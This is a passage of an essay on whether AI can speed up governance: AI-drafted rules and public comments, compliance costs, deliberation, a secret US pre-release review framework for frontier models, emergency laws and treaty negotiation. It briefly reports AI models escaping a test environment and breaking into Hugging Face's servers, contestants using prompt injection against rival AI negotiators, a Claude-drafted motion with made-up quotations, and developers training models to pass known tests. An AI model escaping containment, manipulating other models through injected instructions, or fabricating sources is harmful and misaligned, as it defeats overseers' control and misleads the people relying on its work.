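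Public comments are a hard case that Ascher leaves unresolved. Several agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, already use or test AI on them, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Ascher suggests comparing the AI's summaries of comments on past rules with the agency's own, or checking its work on a new rule against comments that staff consider significant.

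Random sampling would also help, but perhaps not enough. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments and staff read 300 at random without finding an important argument that the AI missed. They could then be 95% confident that the AI had missed such arguments in fewer than about 100 comments (1%). But DOT must respond to each significant issue raised, and a court could strike down a rule because the agency ignored one. Staff can reduce this risk by reading every long submission from a company, union or expert group themselves, since the arguments in those are most likely to reappear in a lawsuit.

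In a Public Citizen memo, Skerry (2026) goes further than Ascher and argues that the federal government should not use AI in rulemaking at all. That seems too strict for tasks such as finding duplicate comments, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that agencies should try the tools, but "with a lot of skepticism".

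Ascher's position is demanding because it treats nearly all substantive AI work as a draft that needs full review. Agencies already supervise experienced staff less closely than new recruits, and might reasonably relax supervision of an AI with a long record of accurate work on a particular task. But they would need to keep that record, and it would provide little evidence of how well the AI would handle a new kind of rule.

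### AI-drafted rules in court

No court appears to have ruled on a challenge to a regulation on the grounds that AI drafted it. The closest decision concerns grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. In 2025 two DOGE staff members gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of these grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The government then cancelled more than 1,400 grants. The staff member who wrote the prompts later testified that he had not defined DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term (Miami Herald, 2026).

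In May 2026 a federal court ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The government had tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers, but the court held that they were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes the exchanges with ChatGPT as unusually direct evidence of discrimination. The government cancelled one grant after ChatGPT's answer described the project as exploring "a Black-led project".

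The court ruled on constitutional grounds, not on the quality of a rule's reasoning, so the ruling does not settle how courts will treat an AI-written preamble. It does suggest that an agency cannot blame the software for a bad reason it adopted. A court overturned the fast decision the following year, which shows that deciding quickly may achieve little.

Challengers could win that case because they had the prompts. Dooling argues that people who want to challenge an AI-drafted rule usually won't know that AI drafted it. Agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings, and AI text can pass for human writing, according to the abstract of Dooling's forthcoming paper, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). The presumption of regularity makes this lack of information harder to overcome, because courts assume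 that officials did their jobs properly unless a challenger has good evidence otherwise. Dooling accepts that AI and other outside helpers can legitimately assist, but regards policy decisions as "human terrain".

A court could judge a rule by its stated reasons, so who drafted it may not matter if the preamble is sound and answers the comments. This works well for visible mistakes such as an invented study, but less well if officials chose a policy because an AI recommended it and then had the AI write a plausible justification. The document would look the same as one that recorded real deliberation.

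Keeping the prompts would help, and Ascher wants the officials who review AI output to see them. But by default DOT deletes prompts and outputs after seven days, although staff must first move any official records into a separate system. A prompt that nobody saved could be deleted before the public saw the proposed rule. Disclosing the prompts would take little time, and might save some later by reducing disputes about how the agency reached its decision.

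### Extra comments and faulty filings

AI also helps people who want to influence, delay or overturn a rule. A company could generate a detailed comment on every paragraph, with a separate economic analysis for each. Campaign groups could produce thousands of comments that make the same point in different words. Agencies can group near-copies easily, so comments that raise new issues add more work. If AI halves the time it takes to answer each issue but commenters raise three times as many, replying takes 50% longer in total.

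Some of this extra work is worthwhile. A small company that can't afford a lobbyist might use AI to explain a problem that officials had missed. But an agency must read a comment to tell whether it is useful, while the sender may have spent only a minute on it. The same imbalance exists in lobbying, where one organisation could send each legislator a tailored briefing.

In a lawsuit over the Trump administration's mass layoffs, the lawyer Jason Greaves used Claude to draft a motion filed on 6 May 2026, citing "tight time constraints". Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* reports that the motion contained made-up quotations. Greaves had asked a colleague to check the facts and had looked over the cited cases himself, but the errors remained. He then had to explain them to the judge in a written declaration. The motion did not concern a regulation,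 but similar errors could easily delay a challenge to one.

### The cost of obeying rules

AI may help governance more by reducing the cost of compliance than by speeding up drafting. Companies oppose rules partly because compliance is expensive, and governments often give them months or years to prepare. If AI made preparation faster and cheaper, lawmakers could shorten these delays and revise rules more often.

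O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to take over many of the tasks that AI regulation would impose on developers, such as testing models, monitoring for security incidents, writing transparency reports and training employees. They cite California's estimate that initial compliance with its consumer privacy law would cost companies about $55 billion. They also cite an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks, which suggests that the savings for most companies would be modest.

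In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm expects AI to bring compliance costs so close to zero that governments can ignore them when debating most regulations. He argues that compliance is mainly the simpler, more routine kind of legal work. Randomised experiments have found that AI tools help law students finish typical legal tasks faster, and usually better. Ohm also reviews the EU's AI Act and finds that AI could at least partly automate every duty the Act creates, because most involve documents, data or code.

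Ohm cites a German case in which better AI made a legal duty stricter without an amendment to the law. EU copyright law lets website owners opt out of some automated copying if they do so in a "machine readable" way. People had mostly taken this to mean special files written for software. A Hamburg court reasoned that ordinary terms of service could qualify, because current language models can read them.

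Ohm's prediction depends on a narrow definition of compliance cost. The definition covers paperwork and the judgement involved, but not the changes a rule is meant to bring about. If a law bans facial recognition, AI can write the police department's compliance report for almost nothing, but the department still has to find other ways to investigate crimes. For an AI developer, the equivalent costs might be a delayed release, weaker performance or a cancelled product. Companies often care most about these costs.

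Some compliance costs will also remain. Ohm accepts that AI cannot fully automate a duty to consult users or obtain a board's approval, and that compliance with vague rules will be hard to automate. O'Keefe and Frazier add physical tasks, such as guarding a data centre, and safety tests that require human participants. Companies must also pay to set up and run the AI software, and some will face large bills when it makes a mistake, since they would presumably remain liable.

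Ohm answers sceptics by saying that if AI is too unreliable for routine compliance work, it clearly needs more regulation. That may be true, but the rules would still be expensive to obey, so the sceptics' point about cost remains. He also warns that cheap compliance could tempt governments to write rules too complex for people to understand, which would make the review problem worse.

The largest gains in speed might come from letting companies' systems deal directly with regulators' systems. O'Keefe and Frazier imagine near-instant exchanges in which the regulator's AI could store a company's confidential details securely, and officials would read them only if a later dispute required it. A company that properly used an approved compliance system might face fewer inspections, or be presumed to have obeyed the law. When a rule changed, the government could update the approved tools instead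 of waiting for every company to redesign its procedures.

This would remove many of the delays caused by letters, meetings and unanswered questions. But if the regulator's system misread a rule, thousands of companies could follow the same bad advice before an official noticed. A company could also reword the description of its product until the system approved it, and two systems built on the same model might miss the same problem. Regulators would therefore need to audit a sample of the exchanges and let companies appeal to a person. Difficult appeals might take weeks, but they would no longer hold up routine questions.

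## Deliberation time and legitimacy

Much of the time it takes to make a rule is spent waiting, which faster drafting does little to shorten. Some of this waiting serves no purpose, as when a report goes unread or a file sits in a queue because an office has too few staff. But during other periods that look just as idle, people are learning how a proposal would affect them, bargaining over it, raising objections and deciding whether they can accept it. Cutting queues speeds up governance and does little harm, but speeding it up by cutting deliberation may change the decision or leave people less willing to obey it.

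### Telling deliberation from queueing

One way to tell deliberation from queueing is to ask whether removing the waiting period would deprive anyone affected of a real chance to understand the decision, change it or refuse it. If so, the period is deliberation. Otherwise it is queueing, and an agency should shorten it as far as AI or extra staff allow. An objection period still serves its purpose when nobody objects, because people had the chance to.

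Requests under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public ask for government records, are a clear case of delay caused by queueing. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, the backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and the Department of Education averaged 171 days to complete a simple request. At the current rate, AI's time horizon doubles about one and a half times in 171 days. AI could search the files and suggest what to black out without anyone losing a say in decisions.

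A comment period is mostly time for deliberation. A trade union that wants to comment has to notice the proposal, work out what it means, ask its members and agree on a position. AI might cut the second step from days to an hour, but the members still need time to answer. So an agency could perhaps shorten a 60-day period somewhat, but not to a week. The Department of Transportation took eight months after comments closed to finish a rule with 18 comments, and that delay looks much more like time spent waiting in a queue than deliberation.

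When legislators question witnesses at a public committee hearing, the few hours of questioning are nearly all deliberation, because members can follow up evasive answers. Some of the weeks beforehand are spent waiting for a free date, which benefits nobody, but members also need time to read the evidence. An AI summary can shorten the reading, but a member who hasn't understood the subject may fail to notice an evasive answer and move on to the next prepared question.

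An election campaign gives voters time to learn about the candidates and opponents time to organise. Counting the votes is closer to queueing, except for the time allowed for recounts and legal challenges. The years between elections are harder to classify. They give a policy time to show results before voters judge it, but a four-year term spans about 13 doublings at the current rate, so voters may be judging decisions about models that nobody uses any more.

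Companies that want to delay a rule can abuse the test by saying they need longer to study it. Records of what changed during past consultation periods can help check such claims. If an agency's consultations have not changed a rule in years, they may only be delaying its decisions, or officials may not be listening, and more time would not help in either case.

### Reasons that officials can answer for

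Part of the case for deliberation is that a government owes reasons to people who oppose a law, since they have to obey it too. Once officials give their reasons, opponents can point out a factual mistake, go to court or campaign to replace the people responsible. This works only if someone understands the reasons well enough to defend them, abandon them if they prove false, and take the blame. Understanding takes time, so on this view officials cannot legitimately make decisions faster than they can understand the reasons for them.

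AI can supply the reasons without breaking this requirement, provided officials come to understand them. Suppose a minister delays a model's release because an AI-written paper gives five reasons, and a week later the developer disproves two. A minister who understood the paper can say whether the other three justify the delay, but one who merely signed it has to ask the AI again and may get new reasons for the same decision. A committee could test the minister's understanding by asking them to name, without AI help, the facts that would change the decision if they turned out to be false.

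Ministers already sign many papers they have barely read, but a civil servant has usually understood the paper, and a committee can call that person to explain it. If AI drafts a rule and nobody checks it properly, there may be no such person. The AI could answer the committee's questions itself, at greater length than any official, but its explanation might not describe what led to its recommendation.

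Another objection is that people care more about good results than about who understands the reasons. This is persuasive where nearly everyone shares the goal, as in detecting benefit fraud, but weaker where people disagree about it, as in deciding how much risk of disaster to accept in return for faster medical research. An official who accepts an AI's judgement on that question adopts someone's values without being able to identify whose they are.

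An AI that explained a paper to a minister, argued the other side and tested the minister's understanding could cut days of reading to hours. This might do more to speed up decisions legitimately than having AI write the paper.

### The Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis is some evidence that leaders decide differently when they have less time. President John F. Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Many of his advisers at first favoured bombing the sites. On 22 October, after days of argument, he announced a naval blockade instead. His brother Robert, the attorney general, who took part in the discussions, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes this passage to support its argument about asymmetric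 acceleration.

Robert Kennedy was judging a hypothetical, and he had reason to present his brother's decision favourably. But the advisers did move from bombing towards a blockade over several days. AI could have set out the case for a blockade on the first morning, but it is less clear that those who wanted to bomb would have changed their minds any sooner.

The crisis is a good argument for giving leaders time to think, but it provides little evidence about public consultation. The advisers met in secret, and the public had no part in the choice and learned of it only when the president announced it. Waiting was also dangerous, because Soviet crews were preparing the missiles while the advisers deliberated.

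### Experiments on AI-assisted deliberation

Researchers have tried using AI to help ordinary people deliberate. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which a team led by Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works. People in groups of up to five each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several statements of the group's common ground. Another predicts how each person would rank them, and the system uses these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election. The participants then rank the leading statements themselves, criticise the winner and receive revised versions.

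British participants endorsed the AI mediator's statements more than those of human mediators, and were less divided afterward. The AI wrote a statement in seconds, while a human needed several minutes. But each question still took about 15 minutes, nearly all of it for people to read, write and rank. If a human mediator had added five minutes for each of two statements, each question would have taken 25 minutes, so the AI would have made the process only 1.7 times as fast. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives, also argues that AI mediation in general speeds up the mediator but not the participants.

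The larger gain may come from scale, since no human mediator could combine a thousand opinions. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then combining the clusters' statements. Residents could inspect the statement at each level. Nobody has shown that this works, and a statement that a thousand people can endorse may be too bland to guide a decision. The experiments also had no real political stakes, and Tessler and colleagues ask whether people facing such stakes would still take part in good faith or would misstate their opinions to influence the result. They also warn that the opacity of language models can undermine the legitimacy of their output.

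Later work gives reasons for caution about using AI in live discussions. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which groups of three divided money among charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake. In the larger study, 675 people had five-minute discussions with no facilitator or with one of two AI facilitators. The AI did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed closely. Participants still preferred having it, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although quieter members did not speak noticeably more.

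The AI facilitators also changed where the money went. One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received 3.8 to 5.5 percentage points less when an AI was present. Parisi and colleagues think the AI gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them in its summaries. They had not designed the study to measure this effect, so its size is uncertain. But it would worry anyone who wanted to use AI in a public consultation, because participants were more inclined to trust the process while the AI was steering them. The study did not test human facilitators, who might steer groups just as much, and its models date from 2025.

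For government, the most important result would be whether people accept decisions that go against them, which political scientists call losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) comes closest to testing this. An AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of a policy issue, and a visual display showed them alongside the predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment, all 181 participants saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the display considered the process more legitimate and trusted it more.

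That is encouraging, but rating a decision as fair is much easier than obeying one that means losing money or a job. None of these experiments tested whether people comply with binding rules they oppose, or whether their acceptance lasts. A developer that has to delay a model by six months might be harder to satisfy than a volunteer in a study.

Some people may also refuse to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), researchers described deliberation facilitated by either AI or humans to a representative sample of 1,850 Germans. People were less willing to join the AI version and expected it to be worse. This is compatible with the charity study, because participants there had tried the AI and compared it with having no facilitator. But if people who distrust AI stay away, a consultation about AI could lose many of the critics its organizers most need to hear from.

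A more drastic way to save time would be to replace the participants with AI. On a small scale, AI can usefully supplement them. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) used AI to voice absent groups' views in an assembly of 19 students on campus sustainability. The students found that it raised points they had missed but that its answers were sometimes too general. Full replacement has gone less well. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared AI agents with the real participants in a 2017 South Korean exercise on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Although the researchers built the agents from the participants' own survey records, the agents failed to match their initial opinions and gave too little weight to arguments from fellow citizens. Even a perfect simulation would only predict what people would have agreed to, without giving them the chance to agree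 or refuse.

### The undisclosed review of US models

A government can also save time by leaving the public out. In September 2026, Protect Democracy, a US non-profit, sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the rules the government uses to review advanced AI models before release.

The review began that spring. By early May, White House officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). An early draft of the president's order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but the White House scrapped the original order that month, as The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports. The final order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), dates from 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to develop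 classified tests of models' hacking abilities, set the level at which the review would cover a model, and design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The government soon used much stronger powers. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that a Commerce Department directive on 12 June led Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within ninety minutes. The department relied on an export-control power that it had never before used to restrict access to an AI model. It lifted the controls on 30 June.

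On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but would not reveal its contents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Sources described some of the terms for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files private, and only those with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, neither of which it clearly defines.

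Sixty days is about a seventh of the time the Department of Transportation's procedural rule took. Secrecy explains only part of this speed, because a voluntary scheme can also avoid many of the steps that a binding rule requires. Posting the seven-page framework online would have taken minutes, but it would have invited objections from smaller companies, researchers and Congress. Officials would have needed time to answer them, and that time counts as deliberation by the test above.

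TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* reports that the government says parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and security tests could contain classified information. Secrecy is reasonable for the tests themselves, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass them. The government's reasons are weaker for hiding who gets early access or which law permits the review. Protect Democracy says it does not want classified material.

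On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including the framework. It cited national security, confidential business information and the privacy of official advice, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The refusal came 84 days after the original request and despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Asked about the framework in August, the White House official had said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

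Secrecy has drawn criticism from opposing sides. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears arbitrary and burdensome ones. Neither can check whether the framework justifies their concerns. A citizen's AI could analyse the seven pages in seconds, but only if they were public.

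The staff who test models may also be losing some independence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to one of its offices. If outsiders could read the framework, they would at least know which decisions to watch for political interference.

A serious incident that summer suggests that disclosure can be quick. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the complaint, within about six weeks OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. Explaining an incident is easier than agreeing on rules, but the outside evaluators did have time to read the evidence and publish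 their analysis while the lessons were still useful.

### Emergency laws and expiry clauses

A rule that comes too late also fails the public, even if legislators debated it carefully. If a new model helped people make pathogens, few voters would want the government to wait through a 60-day comment period before restricting it.

Elected legislatures can act within days. The UK government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and the bill became law on 25 March. It was more than 300 pages long and gave officials the power to detain people who might be infectious. This was possible partly because civil servants already had a draft law for an influenza pandemic. Governments could also draft laws for AI emergencies, use AI to keep them up to date, and publish them for debate before an emergency so that deliberation would not delay the response.

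Speed may have contributed to mistakes in applying the law. In May 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes cases in England and Wales, reviewed the first 44 charges under the Act and found that all of them were wrong.

Parliament included two safeguards. Most of the temporary powers expired after two years, and the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep them. In the first review, in September 2020, MPs kept them by 330 votes to 24. But they could only accept or reject the temporary provisions as a whole, so a member who objected to one power could oppose it only by voting against all of them.

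An emergency AI law would probably need to expire sooner, because AI now changes so much in two years. AI could make frequent reviews more useful by compiling a record of how officials had used each power, so that legislators could drop unneeded powers. An expiry clause offers little protection if the legislature keeps renewing the law without looking at such evidence.

Expiry clauses can also end useful rules by accident. A 2015 US law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks. These protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since renewed them for short periods. Protect Democracy says a government clearing house for software flaws depends on the protections. By August 2026 the House and Senate had passed conflicting budget bills, only one of which extended them again. An AI safety rule could lapse in the same way because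 of a dispute about something else.

### Kornbluh's proposal for faster oversight

Karen Kornbluh, who writes the newsletter *AI Accountability Project*, wants to remove delays without giving the executive branch more secret discretion. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), she argues that Congress should write clear duties for AI companies into law, such as reporting safety incidents. Companies would have to prove that their models meet safety standards, and independent testers would check. Technical and security experts would set the standards by a deadline. She cites a plan by Senator Mark Kelly that would give agencies six months.

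The most useful part of the proposal is that if an agency missed a deadline, default rules that Congress had already written would take effect automatically. Congress has used this approach for hazardous waste. At present, a company that dislikes a rule gains from every month of delay, and officials can put off a decision with few consequences for themselves, as the European Commission has with its threshold. A strict default would give both companies and officials a reason to finish. Citizens and state attorneys general could also sue to enforce the rules.

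Defaults have their own risks. Legislators would have to write them before anyone knew what the next models could do, and an agency might rush out a poor standard to avoid a worse default. Lawsuits can also last longer than the delays they are meant to end. But legislators would debate the defaults in public, which would give them a better claim to legitimacy than a framework that only selected companies have seen.

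The scheme would speed up decisions only after Congress had passed the underlying law. Kornbluh wrote at the end of November that members of Congress had begun work on its main elements in the previous few weeks.

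## Negotiating and ratifying international agreements

Unlike Kornbluh's scheme, which needs one legislature to act, an international agreement needs many governments to accept the same text and usually many legislatures to approve it afterward. An AI model could write a plausible treaty on advanced AI in minutes, so the symmetry argument here depends on how much AI can shorten the time governments take to agree.

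### From proposal to entry into force

A treaty normally begins with a mandate, a decision by a group of states to negotiate on a subject. The mandate settles who takes part, how they will make decisions, and often whether the result will be binding. Getting a mandate can take longer than the negotiation, because a state that expects to dislike the treaty can object before talks start.

Delegations then negotiate the text. They can accept only what their governments allow, so they often have to wait for instructions. They also tend to meet in sessions scheduled months ahead, and a point left open in one may wait until the next.

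Signing a treaty is quick, but it usually shows only that a government intends to join. To ratify it, each state then follows its own constitutional process. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve. A government can also leave a signed treaty unratified for years without rejecting it.

A treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it, often after a further waiting period. If negotiators set a low number, the treaty takes effect sooner, but perhaps without the states that matter most. They can also require particular states to ratify, which ensures that those states are bound from the start but lets any one of them block the treaty. Many treaties require new national laws, which some states pass before ratifying so that they comply from the first day.

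AI could shorten the preparation at every step. For example, it could find the national laws that a draft treaty would affect and prepare the amendments before anyone signs. It could do much less to speed up negotiating sessions, governments' instructions to their negotiators, and ratification votes.

### Five treaties compared

| Agreement | Negotiated | Opened for signature | Needed for entry into force | Entered into force |
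|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | July 1963, after almost five years of wider talks | 5 August 1963 | The US, the UK and the Soviet Union | 10 October 1963 (66 days) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 to 1992 | 13 January 1993 | 65 states, then 180 days, and at least two years after opening | 29 April 1997 (1,567 days) |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1994 to 1996 | 24 September 1996 | All 44 states on a list, then 180 days | Not in force after 30 years |
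| Paris Agreement on climate change | December 2011 to December 2015 | 22 April 2016 | 55 parties with 55% of emissions, then 30 days | 4 November 2016 (196 days) |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 2022 to 2024 | 5 September 2024 | Five states, three of them Council members, then about three months | Not in force after its first year |

At METR's current rate, AI's time horizon would double less than once in 66 days and about 14 times in 1,567 days. The treaties in the table are well known rather than a representative sample, so an average would mean little. The table also leaves out proposals that were never signed, which makes treaty-making look faster than it is.

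Negotiation took longer than ratification in most of these cases. If AI had eliminated the time spent negotiating the Paris Agreement, the 328 days from adoption to entry into force would have remained, and the process would have been about 5.5 times as fast. The same calculation for the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a process three to four times as fast. Both exceed the factor of 2 needed to match a doubled pace of AI development, so the serial limit alone doesn't refute the symmetry argument. But the calculation assumes that AI could replace years of bargaining, which is the disputed point.

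States negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in under three years, but it has still not entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even instant negotiation would have shortened the process by less than a tenth of the time since talks began.

The Paris Agreement entered into force quickly partly because each country sets its own emissions target and President Barack Obama could join without a Senate vote. Skipping the vote also made it easier for a later president to leave, and the United States has since left twice. An AI agreement that also avoided legislatures might take effect sooner but be less durable.

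### The 1963 test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty is good evidence that states can act quickly when their leaders want to. It also shows why better evidence may not be enough to produce an agreement.

The United States, the UK and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in October 1958. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how far apart they still were in early 1963. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. Inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also use those visits to spy.

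Research had already narrowed the gap. Washington had once asked for about 20 inspections but reduced the number, partly because better seismology showed that fewer Soviet earthquakes would look like explosions. A misunderstanding also contributed to the dispute. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough, while Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. An agreed record of the conversation, which AI could now produce cheaply, might have exposed the mistake sooner. By the time it was discovered, Khrushchev had already persuaded his colleagues to accept three.

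Better seismology could not settle the remaining difference. Daley points out that each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Opponents of a full ban stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but estimates of how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the construction and the other traces a cheat would leave. Supporters of the ban replied that muffling a test would be difficult and that a country caught doing it would face serious consequences.

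Suppose a monitoring network would catch 90% of secret tests. A senator who can tolerate missing one test in ten would vote for the treaty, while one who can tolerate missing only one in a hundred would vote against it. Raising the detection rate to 95% would change neither vote. It could persuade senators whose tolerance falls between these two, but each senator would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

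The governments avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the ban. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, and in June 1963 President Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests with its own equipment, without sending inspectors. The talks opened on 15 July and produced an agreed text in ten days. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force 87 days after the talks began.

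The United States and the UK proposed a partial nuclear test ban in August 1962, but the Soviet Union turned it down. An AI system searching for compromises would probably have suggested the same thing. The main change over the next year was in what Khrushchev was willing to accept.

The three powers reached agreement quickly by leaving out underground tests, which they continued for more than 25 years. States might similarly limit an early AI treaty to activities they can already observe, such as very large training runs. Such a treaty could be worth having, but governments would have to keep negotiating about the rest, and signing a partial treaty can reduce the pressure to do so.

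### What AI could do during talks

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives several reasons why parties miss agreements that would benefit them all. The parties may not notice the opportunity, or reaching a deal may take too much time or money. One party may be unwilling to reveal private information, or unable to make a promise that others believe. AI negotiators could help with each of these problems, but they depend on monitoring and enforcement to make promises believable.

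The clearest use of AI in negotiations is to search for possible deals. If ten issues are open and each has three possible outcomes, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, packages. Human delegations discuss a small fraction of them. An AI system could score them all against estimates of what each state wants, and might find that one state would accept more inspections in return for longer notice. Forethought also suggests asking what different coalitions would think of each package, to identify the best directions for talks.

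These scores would be only as reliable as the estimates behind them. A model could infer a state's interests from its speeches, votes and earlier treaties, but governments often exaggerate their demands in public to gain an advantage. A system trained on the public record might therefore reproduce the deadlock.

Drafting and translation are easier to speed up. AI could merge amendments overnight and point out where the meaning differs between the official language versions. Small delegations would probably benefit most, since they cannot staff several meetings at once. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), 111 of the countries at a UN dialogue on AI governance in July had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. With better briefings, these countries could contribute sooner, but they might also raise objections they would otherwise have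 missed, which could prolong the talks. The delay would be acceptable for a treaty that more countries understand.

The most novel use of AI is to keep secrets during negotiations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI delegates could negotiate with one another, report only the deal and forget everything else. Suppose that in 1963 Washington would have accepted as few as five inspections and Moscow as many as six. Each government could have given its true limit to an AI delegate. The delegates would have found the overlap and reported a number, without telling either government how much further the other would have gone.

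States would still be tempted to bluff. Washington could have told its delegate that it needed six, hoping for a better result, and Moscow could have said that it would accept no more than five. The delegates would then have reported that no deal was possible. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved more generally in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller have private limits that may or may not overlap, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Treaties differ from sales, but even perfect secrecy would not give states a reason to tell their own delegates the truth.

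States would also have to trust that the system forgets. Forethought adds that tools for making binding commitments could lead humanity to lock in choices before it is wise enough to make them well. A treaty that AI enforced automatically might be hard to correct if its drafters had misunderstood the technology.

### Experiments with AI negotiators

The best-known experiment used the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and often betray one another. Meta described an AI player called Cicero in *Science* in 2022. One part of Cicero predicted what the other players would do and chose a plan, and a language model wrote messages to support that plan. Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, about twice its opponents' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

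Like states, the players had to cooperate with rivals and could not enforce promises. But every player knew the rules and what the others needed to win, whereas diplomats may not know what another government wants most. Each round of talks lasted minutes, and no agreement needed a parliament's approval. Cicero was also trying to win, so its score measures how well AI can serve one side rather than whether it helps everyone reach agreement.

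Researchers at MIT later ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, and staged more than 100,000 negotiations between them. Warm negotiators reached deals more often. Some contestants used prompt injection, slipping instructions into a message to manipulate the other side's model. If a state's AI delegate knew the state's secret negotiating limits, a single successful attack could reveal them all.

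The Habermas Machine is closer to a treaty mediator, since it searches for statements that a whole group can endorse. But its participants spoke for themselves, whereas a diplomat who likes a compromise still needs permission to accept it and has to consider whether a legislature will approve it months later.

None of these experiments measured whether AI shortens a negotiation between governments. A more informative trial would use AI in low-stakes talks, such as those over a fisheries agreement, and compare the number of sessions with the number in similar talks that didn't use it. Another would give AI delegates the declassified instructions from past negotiations and test whether they find deals that the diplomats missed. The second trial would need careful design, because the model's training data may include the outcome of the talks.

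### Scarce analysis or conflicting interests

Optimists can argue that treaties are slow because analysis and trust are scarce. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that states later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. Much of the technical groundwork existed before formal negotiations began in 1994, which probably helped states finish the text in under three years. If AI could do comparable work in two years, governments would be ready for a political opportunity much sooner. Daley similarly wants governments, laboratories and chip makers to start joint tests in short cycles, before treaty positions become fixed.

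Sceptics can argue that treaties are slow because states want different things. The recent talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, support this view. States began discussing these weapons in 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and decides by consensus. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two more years working on possible rules, but left open whether the rules would be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

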